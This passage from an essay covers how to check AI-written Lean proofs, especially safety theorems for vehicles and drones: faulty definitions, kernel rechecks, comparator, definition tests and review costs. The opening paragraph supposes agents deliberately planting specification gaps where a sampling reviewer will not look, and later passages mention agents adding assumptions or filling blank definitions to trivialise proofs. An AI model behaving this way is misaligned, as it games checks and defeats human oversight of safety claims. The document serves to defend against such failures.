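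The evidence for these conditions is uneven. AI already writes faulty definitions that get past reviewers, though apparently by accident. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both going beyond the task and deception. But the formalization studies have not reported an agent planting a gap in a specification to serve its own aims, so this concern still rests on argument. If agents do plant gaps, checking a random sample of definitions will be less reassuring than it is for honest mistakes. A reviewer who reads a random half of the definitions has an even chance of reading any given faulty one, but a system that could predict which half the reviewer would read could put the gap in the other half.

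A specification can also fail when the system has no hidden aims. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that normally tracks harm can stop doing so once a system optimizes for it (Goodhart's law). They conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate to restrain a system that is good at planning. In the expected-loss example, a person made an honest mistake in the specification, and an ordinary search for designs that pass would find the dangerous one.

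### Why the risk is greater than for Fermat's Last Theorem

Many results in pure mathematics, like Fermat's Last Theorem, have statements that are quick to check. In May 2026, Trellis formalized a paper on Ramsey numbers in 12,854 lines of Lean. The Ramsey number r(s, k) is the smallest n such that every network of n points contains either s points all linked to each other or k points with no links between them. The meaning of the paper's main theorem depends on only two new definitions, which take up a few lines in total.

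Ilin and Nugent point out that the statement of Grothendieck's theorem needed no new definitions, which prevented the agent from inventing ones that made the theorem trivial. A team working on a drone doesn't have this protection, because its safety statement does need new definitions.

Specialized statements can rest on many definitions. In the logic textbook that Feng and colleagues formalized, one lemma about the soundness of a proof system depends on 79 Lean declarations from 11 parts of the book. Suppose each new definition independently has a 1% chance of containing a serious, unnoticed mistake. A statement that uses two of them has about a 2% chance of being affected. With 79 definitions, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁷⁹, or about 55%.

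The definitions in a safety theorem are also new, so nobody has had a chance to find their faults by using them. People can come to trust general definitions, such as that of a stochastic integral, by using them, and Tau Ceti's organizers hope this will happen. But the definition of the unsafe set for one model of drone probably appears in only one project, and it may not get a real test until the drone flies.

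Mathematicians also had good reasons to believe Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone formalized it, whereas the formal proof may be the main reason to think a new drone is safe. A one-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have made everyone suspicious, but a short safety proof seems normal. Checking the barrier function for the drifting system took one line of algebra, and the check is just as short when U is empty.

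## Checking definitions, and the human work that remains

A few simple tests would catch most of these empty theorems. On 12 November 2026, eight days before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports them as follows: is the statement right, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Software can do nearly all the work of answering the last three, but people have to answer the first. They can test a definition in several ways before anyone relies on it.

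### A small definition with a mistake in it

Take the braking car again, with speed v on a level road with friction coefficient μ. The gap d in front of it is safe if it is longer than the stopping distance, v²/(2μg). With g = 9.81 m/s², an agent might write this:

```lean
def SafeGap (μ v d : ℝ) : Prop := v ^ 2 / (2 * μ * 9.81) < d

theorem stops_in_time {μ v d : ℝ} (hμ : 0 < μ) (h : SafeGap μ v d)
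    (t : ℝ) : v * t - μ * 9.81 * t ^ 2 / 2 < d
```

Until the car stops, the expression in the last line is the distance it has covered after t seconds of braking. The theorem is true, and the proof, left out here, takes a few lines of algebra.

But Lean defines division by zero as 0. If μ = 0, the stopping distance in `SafeGap` is 0, so every positive gap counts as safe on a frictionless road. The theorem excludes this case by assuming μ > 0. A program that used `SafeGap` without that assumption to choose a following distance could drive right up to the car in front if a friction sensor failed and reported 0.

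### Checks on the proof

An axiom audit with `#print axioms` needs only the name of a theorem. It misses bad definitions and impossible hypotheses, so `stops_in_time` would pass.

Lean exports the finished proof to a file, and an independent kernel rechecks it. Rechecking catches false proofs that exploit a bug in the official kernel, unless the independent kernel has the same bug. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers used an inert export, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere. Lean FRO's *Lean Kernel Arena* tests more than a dozen kernels, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, C# and the typesetting language TeX.

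Rechecking a proof with independent kernels takes little time. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran two on the 17-million-line Riemann proof. One took 28 minutes and the other just over three, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. According to its roadmap, the Lean FRO plans a single command that rechecks a project with every kernel shipped with Lean.

Kernels have bugs. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) records that Lean's developers fixed a flaw in July 2026 that let malicious code prove any statement. Independent kernels can also share a mistake. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* describes a different false proof that both the official kernel and an independent one accepted before a fix. Even a kernel without bugs would accept `SafeGap`, because definitions need no proof.

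Comparator checks an untrusted solution against a trusted file of statements. It would have rejected the extra assumptions that Ilin's agent kept adding to the plasma theorem. Reservoir's *Comparator* explains that the tool builds both files in a sandbox, which limits how their code can affect the rest of the computer. The check is reliable only if the user has not already compiled the solution, because its code could have altered the trusted file.

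Comparator does not catch mistakes in the trusted file. If an engineer copied `SafeGap` into it, comparator would confirm that the solution used the same faulty definition. The meaning of a trusted statement can also change when the library changes. Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, a benchmark that relies on comparator, supports two versions of Lean, each with its own version of Mathlib. Its tests check that the trusted statements compile with both versions, but not that they mean the same thing in both.

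The trusted file can also leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in, which is riskier. In an example from comparator's documentation, the solver has to fill in a blank proposition and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended answer is `True` or `False`, but a solver can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. The documentation therefore requires another check, possibly by a person, whenever a definition is left blank.

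For the barrier theorem, a team could safely let an agent choose the barrier function B if the trusted file stated the three conditions on B and fixed the final bound, such as 0.25%, because any B that met the conditions would work. If the agent could also choose the unsafe set U, it could make U empty, and the bound would be trivially true.

### Tests of the definition

The remaining checks test what a definition means. The simplest use particular numbers:

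```lean
example : SafeGap 0.7 20 30 := by norm_num [SafeGap]
example : ¬ SafeGap 0.4 20 30 := by norm_num [SafeGap]
example : ¬ SafeGap 0 20 30 := by norm_num [SafeGap]
```

The first line is an example that should satisfy the definition. A car at 20 m/s on a dry road needs 29 m to stop, so 30 m is enough. The equivalent test for a theorem is one example that meets all its hypotheses at once, which proves the theorem isn't vacuous. Coelho added such a proof to the theorem about option prices.

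The example should resemble the real system, so a drone hovering in still air is not enough. A theorem can also be vacuous for some values of a parameter without being faulty. In an excerpt Anthropic published from the Fermat run, Claude noticed that a lemma's hypotheses might be impossible to satisfy for most values of its parameter i. That does no harm if the later proof uses only the other values.

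The second and third lines are examples that should fail. Lean accepts the second line, because the car needs 51 m on a wet road and 30 m is too short. It rejects the third because `SafeGap 0 20 30` is true, which reveals the mistake. A similar test, that a drone 4 m above its planned height is unsafe, would have exposed the empty set U. These tests take little work, but they catch a mistake only at values someone thought to try.

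Theorems that a good definition must imply cover many values at once. For example, more friction should never make a safe gap unsafe:

```lean
theorem SafeGap.mono {μ μ' v d : ℝ} (h₀ : 0 ≤ μ) (h : μ ≤ μ') :
    SafeGap μ v d → SafeGap μ' v d
```

This is false for the agent's definition. At 20 m/s, a gap of 30 m counts as safe when μ = 0 but not when μ = 0.4. An AI prover would fail to prove the theorem and would probably find this counterexample, even if nobody had thought about frictionless roads. Changing the definition to `0 < μ ∧ v ^ 2 / (2 * μ * 9.81) < d` fixes the mistake and makes the theorem true.

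Proving harder theorems can test harder definitions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* uses its definitions of the zeta function and related functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem that infinitely many primes leave remainder a when divided by q, if a and q have no common factor. That would be very hard to prove from badly wrong definitions. Sutherland similarly used Alpöge's theorem to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. But a wrong definition can still have many of the right properties. If `SafeGap` had a 4 in place of the 2, every required distance would be half what it should be, but more friction would still never increase the required distance.

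A second formalization catches that error. Someone who hasn't seen the first version writes their own, and an AI system tries to prove the two equivalent. An engineer who dislikes division might write

v² < 2μgd.

For gaps d ≥ 0, this agrees with the corrected `SafeGap` for all μ and v. It disagrees with the original at μ = 0, so the proof of equivalence would have failed there.

AI can do this at scale when the source is already formal. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes translating 1,276 statements into Lean from a textbook written for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. Software generated a correctness condition for each translation. AI models translated 97% of the statements and proved that these conditions held. People solved six very hard cases in about two working days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole task would have taken people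 more than two and a half years.

A safety requirement usually starts as ordinary language, so at least one of the two versions depends on someone's interpretation of it. Two authors can also make the same mistake. Both definitions of a safe gap omit the driver's reaction time because they come from the same formula.

The last check, which programmers call mutation testing, is to change a definition deliberately and see whether the proof breaks. If the 2 in `SafeGap` were changed to a 4, the definition would accept a 30 m gap on the wet road, where the car needs 51 m. `stops_in_time` would then be false, so its proof should fail. If the proof still succeeded, the theorem's hypotheses might contradict each other, or the theorem might not depend on the definition. The theorem about sums of even numbers fails this test, because its proof also works for multiples of three.

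Some changes should leave the proof intact. For example, replacing the 2 with a 1 would double the required stopping distance, and the theorem would still be true. A proof can also break for a trivial reason, such as a command that works only with a particular number. Asking for a counterexample to the changed theorem is therefore safer than relying on an error message.

Different tests catch different mistakes. Each row below starts from the corrected `SafeGap` and introduces one mistake.

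| Mistake | Caught by the safe example? | By the unsafe examples? | By the friction theorem? | By the second definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out μ > 0 | No | Only if one has μ = 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Has 4 in place of 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Also requires d < 0, so no gap is safe | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ignores reaction time | No | Only if the tester thinks of it | No | Only if its author thinks of it |

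AI can write the code for all of these tests and run them at almost no cost. People still have to supply some of the expected answers, because an agent that left reaction time out of the definition may also leave it out of the tests.

### Palomar

Many people who want to rely on an AI-written proof don't know how to run these checks. Palomar is a registry that runs the mechanical ones for them. It comes from the Lean FRO and ICARM, an institute for computer-aided mathematics. Terence Tao, who is on its scientific advisory board, announced in his What's new blog post *Palomar* that the registry was open for submissions.

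Palomar also helps readers judge what a statement means. Reservoir's *PalomarTemplate*, a model project for submitting results, splits the code into two main files. `Challenge.lean` contains the statements and the definitions they need, and `Solution.lean` connects them to the proofs. Palomar runs comparator on a fixed version of the code, with two independent kernels as well as the official one.

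The challenge file can have at most 1,000 lines, and each definition in it needs a written explanation. It can import only Lean, Mathlib, Tau Ceti and CSLib, a computer science library. Palomar prominently flags any use of Tau Ceti or CSLib because the reader then has to trust more. The proofs can use other packages freely, since comparator checks the result.

Submitters also have to declare where the result comes from, how they used AI and whether anyone has reviewed the work. The registry publishes the exact statement and any review comments. The template includes a warning that a passing check does not establish that a result is faithful to its source, new, important or peer-reviewed. In February, GasStationManager's *VibeRegistry / slopnet* (2026) had described a similar registry where experts could sign off on the meaning of each statement.

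The import rule would make the barrier theorem harder to submit. Its statement needs the definitions of a stochastic integral and a solution, which are in Coelho's finance library, and a challenge file can't import that library. A submitter would have to fit the definitions into the 1,000 lines or get them into Mathlib or Tau Ceti first, but either way a reader could find them.

### How long the reading takes

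*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that people can supervise AI mathematics because checking that a formal statement matches its source takes far less work than checking the proof. This is clearly true of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a one-line statement. The statement of a safety theorem takes longer to check because the reader has to work through its definitions and the definitions those depend on.

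The reader starts with the final theorem and lists its assumptions and every definition it mentions. The reader then adds the definitions those use, and so on, stopping at anything in a trusted library. The list leaves out the proofs, which may be millions of lines long, but includes notation, because contributors can define what a symbol such as ≤ means for a project's own types of object.

Suppose the list has 300 definitions and an expert needs 20 minutes to read each one. Reading them all takes 100 hours, which costs $10,000 at $100 an hour. If 240 are already in a library that other experts have checked, the expert only has to read the other 60, which takes 20 hours.

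| | One project | Ten projects |
|---|---|---|
| Every project reads all 300 definitions | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Experts check 240 shared definitions once, and each project reads its own 60 | 100 hours | 280 hours |

Reuse saves no time on the first project, and someone has to pay for the 80 hours of work on the shared definitions. Reuse also spreads any mistake in a shared definition to all ten projects, although ten groups of users are more likely to notice it than one.

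Twenty minutes may be too little for new definitions. Ilin and Nugent's expert spent a week on code with 62 new definitions. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is about 39 minutes per definition, though the expert also read the rest of the code and judged its quality. The logic textbook project by Feng and colleagues took about three hours of expert time per item, including repairs. At that rate, even the 60 project-specific definitions would take 180 hours. None of these figures includes time for the measurements that justify the physical assumptions.

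In EconCSLib, the statements for a paper can use definitions from the library's shared part, which no person has validated. Garg argues that readers need to check only that paper's short file of statements. Until someone validates the shared definitions, though, readers also have to check them in the shared code or take them on trust.

### What AI reviewers can take over

An AI reviewer can read 300 definitions much faster than a person can, and can help decide which ones people should read. In tests by Mei and Douglas, GPT-5.5 missed 11% of incorrect statements and flagged 12% of correct ones. If it has the same error rates on definitions, and 15 of the 300 are faulty, it would flag about 13 of the faulty definitions and 34 of the good ones. A person could read those 47 in about 16 hours, instead of the 100 hours needed for all 300, but one or two faulty definitions would remain among those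 nobody read.

A second AI reviewer helps only if it misses different mistakes. Let m be the share of faulty definitions that each reviewer misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always miss the same ones. The share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If each reviewer's miss rate m is 10%, two independent reviewers both miss 1% of the faulty definitions. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 5.5%, so the second reviewer reduces the number that get through by less than half.

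The evidence on independence is mixed. Codex found a serious error in Claude's definition of a reductive group, so a model from another company can catch what the first one missed. Copies of one model can also correct each other. On the third day of the Fermat run, one Claude agent pointed out that another's planned proof relied on a false claim about the coefficients of certain functions, and the second agent checked this and dropped the plan. But all the AI judges that Mei and Douglas compared accepted the theorem about an impossible list of zeros. I suspect models share misreadings more often than calculation errors, but nobody seems to have measured this for safety definitions.

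To measure how often reviewers miss the same mistakes, a team could alter 20 definitions in the ways described above, mix them with the originals and record which altered ones each reviewer misses. If two reviewers each miss four of the 20 and three of those are the same, their errors are far from independent, since chance alone would give an overlap of about one. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, so the test could make reviewers look better than they are.

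People confirmed most of the AI judges' objections in Zhang and colleagues' study, but human reviewers also disagree with one another. Checking definitions can also take more than one kind of knowledge. A Lean expert would probably notice that `SafeGap` divides by zero, while an engineer who works on brakes would ask about reaction time. If no one knows both subjects, two people have to read the definitions closest to the safety claim, and the 20 hours for the project's own 60 definitions could become 40.
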